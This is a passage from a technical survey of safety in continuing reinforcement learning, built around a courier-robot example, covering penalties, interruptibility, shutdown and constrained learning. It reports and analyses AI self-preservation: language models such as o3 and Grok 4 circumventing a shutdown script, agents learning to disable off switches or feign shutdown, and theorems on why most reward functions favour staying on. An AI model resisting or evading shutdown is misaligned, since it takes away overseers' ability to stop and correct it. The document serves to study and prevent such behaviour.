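| **Breakdown followed by a reset** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Wall broken once** | 0.9 | 9.9 | about 1,000 | no finite penalty |

Making the agent more patient strengthens the deterrent effect of a final breakdown but weakens that of the penalty that protects the wall. If a designer raises γ during training, as Naik and colleagues suggest, a penalty of 50 protects the wall at first but stops doing so once γ passes about 0.998.

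The penalty lowers the policy's bias, but bias only breaks ties between policies with equal gain, so the courier would still take a shortcut worth a ten-thousandth of a point per step. Minimizing regret doesn't deter it either, because a courier that leaves the wall standing falls another 0.1 behind the best gain at every step, and its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. Any learner with a sublinear regret bound must eventually break the wall.

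Average reward does reflect permanent damage to the agent itself. If the courier drives into a canal and can't get out, it gets no more reward, and its average falls to zero. Damage to someone else, such as the owner of the wall, lowers the average only if it keeps lowering the courier's rewards, so the objective deters that damage much less.

A harm can also recur forever without affecting the average, as long as it becomes rare enough. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) combines the environment with an automaton, a machine that tracks whether the agent is meeting a written specification, and lets the agent reset this machine for a penalty. One specification requires a condition to hold permanently from some point on. An agent with unlimited memory could satisfy the condition for one step before resetting, then for two steps, then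 three, and so on. After a thousand resets, about half a million steps have passed, so a penalty of 100 per reset averages about 0.2 per step, and this average keeps shrinking towards zero although the resets never stop.

### How large a penalty theory requires

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask when a penalty guarantees that the best policy avoids failure. They study discounted problems in which actions have predictable results and failure is final. Some states are not failures themselves but make failure unavoidable, such as that of a car too close to a wall to brake. Massiani and colleagues assume that, once failure is unavoidable, it happens within T steps. They prove that every penalty above a finite threshold p* then makes all the best policies safe wherever safety is still possible. These policies also earn as much as any safe policy can. For a system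 that moves in steps, the threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + D/γ − V] / γᵀ

Here R is the highest reward available once failure is unavoidable, and V is the lowest value of the best safe policy across all states where failure is still avoidable. D is the highest reward for an unsafe step minus the lowest reward for a safe one.

Dividing by γᵀ can make the threshold very large, because a short-sighted agent gives little weight to a distant penalty. With T = 50, the division multiplies the expression in brackets by about 1.7 at γ = 0.99 and by about 194 at γ = 0.9. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest event that makes failure certain. In one of their examples, a simulated satellite earns 1 per step for being near the right altitude, even if it is moving too fast to stay in orbit. With γ = 0.6, a penalty of 111 was needed to make every best policy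 safe.

The courier keeps working after it breaks the wall, so its failure is not final. Massiani and colleagues remark that their theorem still holds if the designer raises the penalty to cover whatever the agent can earn after failing, which discounting keeps finite. They leave the derivation to the reader. For the wall, the extra amount is 0.1γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Each discount factor therefore has a sufficient penalty, but no single penalty works for all of them, and the argument does not establish a sufficient penalty for average reward.

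The proof also relies on exact values. A neural network only approximates them, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case. They warn that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration, so a designer can't simply choose an enormous one as a precaution.

### Limiting how often the robot falls

The right reset cost is hard to guess, partly because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If both of the courier's wages double, its threshold doubles to 200. Hisaki and Ono tried fixed costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on a simulated ant, which performed best with a cost of 10. Zhang and Ross had found that the reset cost made little difference to their results, so its importance seems to vary with the algorithm and the task.

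Hisaki and Ono's method, RVI-SAC, lets the designer choose an acceptable frequency of falls instead, such as one in every thousand steps. Let ρ be the average reward before any reset cost, ρ_reset the share of steps that end in a fall, and ε the limit. The method looks for the policy with the highest ρ for which ρ_reset is at most ε. It does this through a single expression, called a Lagrangian:

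ρ − λ(ρ_reset − ε)

The agent adjusts its policy to maximize this, while the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ, which can't be negative, to minimize it. (The paper prints the term λε with a minus sign, apparently by mistake, since λ would then only rise.) For a fixed λ, the best policy is the one with the highest ρ − λρ_reset, which is the average reward with a penalty of λ for each reset. The algorithm raises this penalty when the robot falls more often than the limit allows and lowers it when the robot falls less often. To estimate how often the robot falls, it trains a second value function with a signal of 1 for each fall and 0 otherwise. On the ant, this performed well without anyone tuning the penalty by hand.

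This approach runs into a difficulty in the courier example. If the owner accepts one breakdown per thousand steps, the best the courier can do is travel fast on a tenth of its steps, earning an average of 1.1 per step. No reset cost makes this mixture the only best choice. Below 100 the courier should always travel fast, above 100 it should always travel carefully, and at exactly 100 every mixture is equally good. Massiani and colleagues prove the same point with a two-action example, in which the correct penalty makes all policies equally good, including ones that break the limit. RVI-SAC's cost could therefore swing around 100, so that the courier meets the limit on average while alternating between periods of careful travel and periods of frequent breakdowns.

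A limit on the long-run frequency of failures also doesn't rule out breaking the wall. One broken wall in an unending run has a long-run frequency of zero, so it satisfies the limit even if ε is 0. For the same reason, the limit allows any number of breakdowns in the courier's first year, as long as they become rare enough later.

### Charging for as long as the harm lasts

A one-time penalty fails to protect the wall because the courier keeps getting extra reward from the shortcut. The designer can instead penalize the courier by c on every step after it breaks the wall. The courier then receives 1.1 − c per step instead of 1, so any c above 0.1 deters it, at every discount factor and under average reward.

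Thomas and colleagues use a lasting charge of this kind in their theory. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. Rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max, and a violation follows at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable. If actions have predictable results, the best policy never makes a violation unavoidable as long as

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

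With rewards between −1 and 1 and H = 10, the per-step penalty has to exceed about 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and 1.2 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the threshold approaches −r_min, which is 1 here, so for a very patient agent, each step in the unsafe state only has to be worse than the worst step elsewhere. The required per-step penalty stays finite in this limit, while the one-time penalty for the wall grew without bound.

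In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues end the run at a violation and give the final state a value of −C/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of all future penalties. On simulated robots, their algorithm performed as well as or better than methods without a learned model, with a fraction of the violations. Replacing the future penalties with a single value doesn't work under average reward, because their sum would be infinite, so the agent has to receive each penalty as it comes. Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to environments with chance events, but its formula gives a usable penalty only if unsafe actions are clearly riskier than safe ones.

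If a run continues after the violation, the courier's state has to record it. Otherwise the same street would give a reward of 1.1 at some times and less at others, and nothing in the state would connect the difference to what the courier did. The street may still show a broken wall, but it won't show an injured pedestrian who has left. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study a related problem in which an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, becomes more likely to end the run as the costs of bad behaviour accumulate. They prove that the agent can act optimally if it knows only the current state and the running total of past costs. If it doesn't know the costs, it has to learn them from when the observer does and doesn't end the run.

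A courier that is penalized on every step for a recorded violation has a lasting reason to alter the record or hide the damage. It also loses nothing more by breaking a second wall, unless the penalty rises with each violation. If the run can end, too high a per-step penalty makes ending it attractive. With c = 2, the courier earns −0.9 per step after breaking the wall, so a breakdown that ended the run would improve its total unless the terminal penalty were large.

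A permanent penalty also creates a trap, because a courier that has broken the wall can never again earn as much reward as a careful one. Proofs about average reward no longer apply if they assume that the best achievable average is the same from every state. A courier that breaks the wall by accident while exploring is penalized for the rest of the run, although the penalty can no longer prevent anything.

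If the charge lapses after a thousand steps, the courier can recover from its mistake, but the total charge is then finite and again has no effect on average reward. The designer can avoid both problems by charging the courier until it rebuilds the wall. Rebuilding closes the shortcut, so the courier can't escape the charge and keep the extra 0.1. This works only if someone can undo the damage and the repair also removes the benefit, and neither is true of an injury to a pedestrian.

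## Whether agents still accept interruption and shutdown

Designers cannot foresee and penalize every harm, so the owner of a courier robot also needs a way to stop it. An interruption makes the robot do something else for a while before the same run continues, while a shutdown ends its activity for good. In a run without end, some learning agents provably come to choose actions as if they will not be interrupted, but the lack of an end tends to give an agent more reason to avoid shutdown.

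### Learning as if nobody had interfered

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, which earns it nothing. If every attempt takes equally long, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner only meant to keep it dry. An agent that learns from interruptions in this way might also learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

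Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When someone presses a button, an interruption policy written by the designer may take over and, for example, steer a robot away from a cliff. The probability that it takes over is at most θ, which the designer raises towards 1 during the run. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still comes to choose the actions that would be best without further interruptions.

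This definition applies to tasks without episodes. It uses discounted rewards and, like deviation regret, compares policies from whatever situation the agent has reached, so a courier in a canal can still meet the definition.

Whether an agent passes can depend on one term in its learning rule. Suppose the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in S′. Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both move their estimate Q(S, A) towards a target:

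Q-learning: R + γ max Q(S′, a)

Sarsa: R + γ Q(S′, A′)

Here A′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the best available action a, even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its estimates include any reward lost to interruptions.

In a two-state example with γ = 0.5, the agent starts in the first state, where it can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying, or 1 by moving to the second state, where it can keep getting 1 per step. Without interruptions, always taking the action with reward 1 is worth 2. But interruptions in the second state force an action with reward 0. If they succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, while staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa draw A′ from the agent's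 own policy whenever an interruption forces its action.

### A button that sometimes has no effect

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the button always worked, a courier interrupted every time it visited a certain street would never learn what its other actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail occasionally, and less often as the run continues.

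On the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n, and an interruption fails with probability at least c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. The agent therefore explores without being interrupted with probability at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps getting chances to explore. If the failure rate fell in proportion to 1/n instead, the corresponding sum would stay below 3, and the agent might stop learning about that state.

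With both constants set to 1, the button fails 1% of the time on the 10,000th visit and 0.1% of the time on the millionth. If someone presses the button on every visit, the agent takes on average only about 14 exploratory steps of its own over those million visits. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows learning further.

An occasional failure may be acceptable when a robot is out in the rain, but a single failure at the edge of a canal could cause permanent harm. The proof doesn't cover the canal because it assumes a communicating environment, which has no traps. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result without that assumption, for an ideal agent that considers every deterministic environment a program could describe. Its button fails with a probability of up to 1/log(t + 1) at step t, or about 7% after a million steps, and the proof guarantees only that the average shortfall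 in value tends to zero. This agent can't be built because no computer could carry out its calculations.

Many current systems learn by policy gradients, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could be made safely interruptible. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that safe interruptibility does not work with policy gradients. They cite an earlier experiment in which Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown while A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to resist it. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that one way of extending Sarsa to modified actions makes it behave like Q-learning in the long run, even though Sarsa learns about the policy it is following. Learning in this way therefore does not by itself determine whether an algorithm will resist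 interruption.

In a fleet of couriers, each courier may also learn from what happens to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a separate definition of safe interruptibility for this case, because the original does not extend naturally to several learners.

Planned stops are a problem even for one robot. Suppose the owner stops the courier at 2 a.m. every night for maintenance. A safely interruptible courier learns to act as if it will never be stopped again, so it has no reason to finish a delivery or park out of the way beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

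### Why most reward functions favour staying on

An agent can learn from an interruption because the run continues afterwards, but it gets no further experience after a permanent shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) therefore considers agents that already know their environment and follow the best policy for their reward function. It examines how many reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown.

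Suppose an agent chooses one of four states and then stays in it forever. One state, Off, is shutdown, and the other three are different ways of staying on. If the states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step in some order, there are 24 possible reward functions. Off is best under 6 of them, and staying on is best under the other 18, or three quarters. These counts are the same for any discount factor and for average reward. With 99 ways of staying on instead of three, Off would be best under 1% of the reward functions.

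The discount factor matters if staying on takes time to pay off. Suppose the agent has to spend one step in a corridor before it can reach A, B or C. Off is then the better choice if

reward in Off > (1 − γ) × reward in the corridor + γ × highest reward among A, B and C

There are 120 ways to distribute rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the five states. The table shows how many of them make each choice best.

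| | Shutdown best | Staying on best |
|---|---|---|
| **γ = 0** | 60 | 60 |
| **γ = 0.3** | 54 | 66 |
| **γ = 0.9** | 30 | 90 |
| **Average reward** | 30 | 90 |

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Their theorem for discounted agents holds at every discount factor, but only if the possibilities after one action include a step-for-step copy of those after the other. The delay from the corridor breaks this match, but it doesn't affect their theorem for average reward. That theorem implies that if the agent can never leave shutdown, but could instead settle in any of several other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possible long-run outcomes open.

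In these theorems, "most" means that for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of distributing them among the states favour staying on as favour shutdown. The theorems don't guarantee the three-to-one majority in the example.

The two objectives agree only when an agent is patient enough, and how patient it must be depends on the reward function. Turner and colleagues leave the exact connection between their two results to future work.

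Under average reward, a one-time penalty can't protect an off switch, just as it couldn't protect the garden wall. If the courier receives a penalty of 5 for disabling the switch and then earns 1 on every later step, while shutdown earns it 0, a discounted learner leaves the switch alone when γ is below about 0.83, but an average-reward learner would disable it for any finite penalty.

### From best policies to trained systems

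Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks hide part of the environment's state from the agent. In their theorems, they also count reward functions without considering how likely each one is. A designer could deliberately choose one of the few that favour shutdown. But if shutdown always gave the highest reward, the courier would switch itself off at once, much like an agent whose rewards are all negative.

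In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the argument to agents that learned their goals in training. They consider an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. Suppose its learned reward function makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and another state that the agent can keep returning to gives a reward function that makes the agent prefer to avoid shutdown, if the discount factor is high enough. Both reward functions produce the same behaviour in training, so training gives no reason to expect one over the other. The more states there are to swap with, the more reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

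In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these versions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour requests to stop may also honour them in unfamiliar situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe only if agents thought they had to disempower humanity to prevent being shut down.

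Tests on language models partly support both sides. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also telling the models how to comply.

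Those models had been told to finish a list, so they may have resisted because two instructions conflicted. That conflict ends when the list is finished, but a courier's work never is, so any shutdown interrupts it. Its instructions therefore need to specify whether the work or the shutdown takes priority.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

An agent that ranks every possible run will usually want shutdown to come earlier or later in some runs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under a few further conditions, such an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on, and try to cause shutdown if it expects to do worse. To solve this, he proposes training agents that do not rank every pair of runs.

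Thornley and colleagues call the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A courier that satisfies it prefers ten deliveries to nine if it shuts down after 100 steps in both cases. It has no preference between a run of 100 steps and a run of 200, however many deliveries each contains. "Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one run to another if it reliably chooses that run, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

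Lacking a preference between two runs is different from valuing them equally. If the courier valued them equally, adding one delivery to the longer run would make it choose that run every time. Under POST, the courier would still have no preference between the two runs after that addition.

Outside training, the courier rarely chooses between runs of known length. It chooses between actions that make different lengths more or less likely, so it would not necessarily choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Suppose it could give up five deliveries to reduce the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 1%. However long the run lasted, it would have made five fewer deliveries than it could have made in that time. Thornley and colleagues argue that, given some further plausible conditions, a POST agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to make a longer or shorter run more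 likely.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will have more money if you don't, whether or not you go to jail. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Neutral agents likewise ignore how their actions affect how long they can go on doing useful work, and Thornley and colleagues think this is what makes them safe.

In a continuing task, this indifference could extend to ordinary maintenance. If a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral courier has no reason to spend time recharging to avoid it. The designer would have to count only the owner's shutdown as an end and treat a flat battery as a bad state within the run.

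### When one of the runs has no end

POST can cover endless runs if infinity counts as one more length. The courier then has no preference between stopping after 100 steps and continuing forever. It can still prefer one endless run to another, but it needs a rule such as discounting or average reward to compare them.

It is harder to extend the training method. Thornley and colleagues have the agent play the same small environment repeatedly, in what they call mini-episodes, and reduce its reward for choosing a length it has already chosen often. Collecting a coin of value c in mini-episode i brings a reward of

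λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the current length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the short one in all of its first four mini-episodes. In the fifth, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81 for a short run and by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a long one. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one mini-episode, the best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible within it.

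Each part of this method depends on runs that end. The next mini-episode can't begin until the last one is over, so an endless run would stop the training. The formula needs a finite number of possible lengths, and no agent can give equal probability to infinitely many. The designer could group the lengths, for example into less than a day, less than a month, and everything longer. But the last group would contain both long and endless runs, and training would not discourage the agent from preferring the endless ones.

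The repeated environments must also look identical to the agent. If a courier could remember its last mini-episode, or see the wall it broke then, it could alternate between short and long runs. It would earn a high reward without choosing at random, so it might never learn to lack a preference between them. Training must therefore reset both the environment and the agent's memory between mini-episodes, although the reward calculation carries over.

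A designer can still train an agent in short runs and then use it in a long one. But any claim about its behaviour there depends on how well its training generalises, which the theorem about the reward formula doesn't cover.

### Coins, buttons and language models

Thornley and colleagues tested the method on nine small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They scored agents on "usefulness", the share of available coins the agent collects given the run length it chose, and on "neutrality", which is highest when the agent presses the button half the time. Agents trained with the new reward learned to be useful and neutral, and did not need many more mini-episodes than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins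 effectively.

The usefulness score doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing shorter runs. Thorstad points out that whenever the longer run offers more coins, an ordinary agent collects more on average than one that chooses each length half the time, and that this gap has no upper limit. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 1,000, the agent that chooses each half the time averages 500.5 coins but still gets a perfect usefulness score. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs.

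In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a summary of the same title, they report that the neural networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. They then gave the language models an unfamiliar kind of choice, in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, which a neutral agent should never do.

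| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average probability of paying** | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| **Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice** | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

How much the remaining probability matters depends on how the model picks its answers. A model that always gives its most likely answer would now almost never pay. But most systems draw their answers at random according to the probabilities, and a long deployment gives them many chances to pay. A model with a 30% chance of paying on each of ten independent occasions would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once.

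### Whether the willingness to shut down is stable

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down, however its designer achieved this, will still do so if its environment changes slightly. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can never leave. They call an environment safe if every policy whose value is within a small margin ε of the best reaches those states in at most N steps on average.

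By their measure, two environments are close if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with similar rewards and similar consequences for each action. They prove that if the original environment is safe and the new one is close enough, every policy within ε/2 of the best in the new environment shuts down in at most N + 1 steps on average. The theorem also requires that no state outside the safe set closely resemble a state inside it.

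A counterexample shows why this condition is necessary. The new environment sends the agent to a "playing dead" state wherever the old one would have shut it down. In that state the agent does almost nothing and gets almost no reward, but at each step it can take an action that has a small probability δ of returning it to work. The two environments become closer as δ shrinks, but no near-optimal policy in the new one ever truly shuts down. Because the new environment makes real shutdown impossible, the example could equally describe an honest agent with a faulty off switch.

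This difference might not show up in short episodes, so a test that uses them could pass an agent that would escape in a continuing task. If δ is 0.001, an agent that keeps trying to escape has about a 90% chance of still looking shut down after 100 steps, but it will almost certainly have returned to work after 10,000.

Conversely, an environment can meet the definition of safe while offering little protection. If every action carries a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, any agent will shut down after a million steps on average. Gunter and colleagues also point out that an agent may resist for a while and do harm before it stops. In an unending run, a guarantee of eventual shutdown is weak unless N is small.

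Their theorem also relies on discounting. The measure of closeness gives differences in immediate reward a weight of at most 1 − γ, which falls to zero as γ approaches 1, so the proof doesn't carry over to average reward. The proof also has to start from an environment where shutting down is optimal, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues suggest that few reward functions make shutdown optimal for a patient agent.

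A second theorem doesn't need the agent to be near-optimal. It covers a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change, and limits how much a small change in its inputs or surroundings can reduce its probability of ever shutting down. For sufficiently small changes, the loss is less than the size of the change multiplied by

[1/(1 − λ)] × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] × number of safe states

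In this formula, λ measures how long the agent tends to remain in states from which it might still shut down. If the agent has a 10% chance of leaving them at each step, λ is 0.9, and with one safe state the multiplier is 110. If the chance is 0.1%, λ is 0.999 and the multiplier is about a million. A change of size 0.0001 could then reduce the probability of shutdown by at most about 0.01 in the first case. In the second case the bound is about 100, which is useless because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The theorem's guarantee therefore gets weaker the longer an agent normally runs before stopping.

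More capable models may weaken the bound further. The bound depends on how similarly a model internally represents its inputs in testing and in use, and Gunter and colleagues expect a better model to represent them more differently because it can tell test inputs from real ones. They suggest measuring this difference directly, which would at least show when the guarantee has become too weak to use.

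An agent that keeps learning has no fixed policy, but the theorem can still apply if the agent's changing weights count as part of its state. Each adjustable 16-bit weight then multiplies the number of states by 65,536. The formula for the size of a change multiplies by the number of states, so even a slight shift in the agent's inputs would count as an enormous change, and the bound would no longer limit anything.

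## Whether limits on risk, deviation and side effects hold over an unending run

An owner who can't count on shutdown to prevent every accident can also limit what the courier does while it runs. The limit might cap the chance of an accident, keep the courier close to a trusted policy, or penalize changes to its surroundings. Designers usually set such limits for one episode or one choice. Over an unending run, the small risks, deviations and side effects allowed each time can add up.

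### Small risks over many days

Suppose each day's deliveries carry a 0.1% chance of disaster, whatever happened on earlier days. The chance of at least one disaster in n days is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A fixed daily risk of 0.1% adds up to a total risk of 63% after 1,000 days and over 99.99% after 10,000. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 days, the owner would have to cut the daily risk to about 0.001%. Over an unending run, any fixed daily risk above zero eventually pushes the total past 1%.

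A shrinking daily risk may keep the total chance of disaster low if it shrinks fast enough. If the risk on day k is 0.1% divided by k², the total chance stays below 0.17% forever. If it is 0.1% divided by √k, the daily risk still falls towards zero, but the total chance reaches about 63% after 250,000 days and keeps rising towards certainty.

Some uncertainty doesn't accumulate. If there is a 0.1% chance that the courier's map is wrong about the strength of a bridge, crossing the bridge every day doesn't raise that chance, because the map is either right every day or wrong every day. A guarantee that holds "with 95% confidence" may therefore cover a whole run if the 5% is the chance of one lasting error rather than a new risk each day.

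### Limits on average cost

Researchers often write safety limits as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent must maximise its reward while keeping its expected cost within a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes such methods as unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses because they guarantee the limit only in expectation. A courier limited to 1 unit of expected damage per day could meet that limit by causing no damage on 999 days out of 1,000 and 1,000 units on the other.

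Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding limit on average cost. Suppose the owner wants an average cost of at most 0.01 per step and, with γ = 0.99, limits the discounted total from the start of the run to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A courier that incurs no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 on every later step has a discounted total of about 0.66. It meets the limit, although its long-run average cost is 1 per step, a hundred times the maximum the owner wanted.

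Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, limit the average directly, for a learner that never resets. If cₜ is the cost at step t, between 0 and 1, and τ is the permitted cost per step, they measure the violation after T steps as

violation = (c₁ − τ) + … + (c_T − τ)

For weakly communicating environments, there is a practical algorithm whose constraint violation and regret over T steps grow at most in proportion to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. A second algorithm improves this to √T, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Yu and colleagues achieve √T with an efficient algorithm, and no algorithm can do better on both measures at once, except by logarithmic factors.

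Under these bounds, the average violation per step tends to zero, but the total can grow without limit. Ignoring constants, a bound of √T allows a total violation of 1,000 after a million steps and of a million after a trillion. The average falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% per step, but the total grows a thousandfold. That may be acceptable for late parcels but not for injured pedestrians. Nguyen and Cheng's bound on the number of resets has the same weakness. Like Hisaki and Ono's limit on falls, a limit on average cost also can't rule out a single catastrophe.

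Chen and colleagues prove that in ergodic environments the total violation stays below a constant, however long the run, but the constant can be very large. Suppose there are ten states, every policy spends at least 1% of its time in each, the effects of the starting state fade within about ten steps, and the safest policy stays 0.1 per step below the limit. Even without its logarithms and numerical factors, the bound exceeds 100 trillion. The violation can't grow by more than 1 per step, so it would stay below the bound for the first 100 trillion steps even without the theorem.

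### Saving up permission to do harm

The formula for the violation also lets good behaviour in one period offset bad behaviour in another. Suppose the courier may break down on one step in a thousand, which allows a thousand breakdowns in a million steps. If it travels a million steps without a breakdown, it could then break down on each of the next thousand steps, and its total violation would still be below zero.

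Chen and colleagues' constant bound relies on later costs below the permitted limit cancelling the excess from early learning. To achieve this, their algorithm aims slightly below the limit.

Yu and colleagues build the same feature into the reward. They add the running total of past violations, z, to the agent's state, and replace each reward r with

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the total after the step. This is a form of reward shaping, and the potentials cancel as usual, so the agent's total is its original reward minus Φ of the final z. For a courier rewarded per parcel, a potential that could keep growing was a flaw. Here it is the purpose, since the growing potential is what discourages violations. But Φ is zero whenever z is zero or less, so an agent that has saved up some allowance can spend it without penalty.

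Their method also has practical limits. The designer has to fix the number of steps in advance, and "efficient" means only that computation grows in proportion to a fixed power of that number. With 100 states, four actions and a million steps, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, ignoring constants.

Some proofs don't let episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, count only the excesses and show that their total grows at most in proportion to √K over K episodes, ignoring logarithms. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that if a bound allows offsetting, it guarantees safety only for the final policy, not during learning. They prove that with another algorithm, the total excess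 without offsetting also grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Even without cancellation, √K grows without limit as K increases. The 2023 result also covers tasks of fixed length, and Nguyen and Cheng point out that most such proofs assume that every episode starts from the same distribution of states. In a continuing task, that would be true only if someone reset the environment.

### Rules that must always hold

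For some harms, the owner wants a rule that allows no violations, such as "never enter the canal". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to enforce such rules with a shield, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions both while the agent learns and afterwards. The rules can also involve timing. In one of the paper's examples, a valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens.

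A shield has to account for what can happen after the next step. Suppose the courier is moving at three squares per step and can reduce its speed by one each step. If it keeps its speed for one more step and then brakes, it covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares before it stops. The shield therefore has to block another step at that speed unless at least six squares of road remain before the canal.

To build the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. They find the set of all states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. In each of these states, at least one action is certain to keep the agent in the set, and the shield allows only such actions. If the courier starts in the set, it can never leave. The argument applies one step at a time, so it holds without episodes, discounting or the assumption that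 the agent has finished learning.

A shield needs a correct model. The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment might do that bears on the rule. If it leaves out ice, the courier may start braking six squares from the canal and slide in. The owner also has to think of each rule, because a shield that keeps the courier out of the canal won't protect a garden wall.

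### Shields that tolerate some risk

In many environments every action carries some risk, so a shield that allowed no risk would block them all. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield that allows an action if the agent could then avoid harm for a fixed number of steps with high enough probability. If no action meets this standard, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

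This shield keeps no record of the risks the agent has already taken, so its limit resets at every step even though the environment does not. If the standard permits a 1% risk, the courier may be able to take a 1% risk at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one accident would then be more than 99.99%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the agent a risk budget for the rest of the run. At each step, the expected budget after the action, counting an accident as 1, can't exceed the current budget. Suppose the courier has a budget of 5% and a shortcut carries a 2% risk of an accident. If it takes the shortcut safely, its remaining budget b satisfies

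0.02 + 0.98b = 0.05

so b is about 3.1%. A second shortcut reduces the budget to about 1.1%, and the shield then blocks a third. The courier's total risk from two shortcuts is about 4%, and three would have brought it to nearly 6%.

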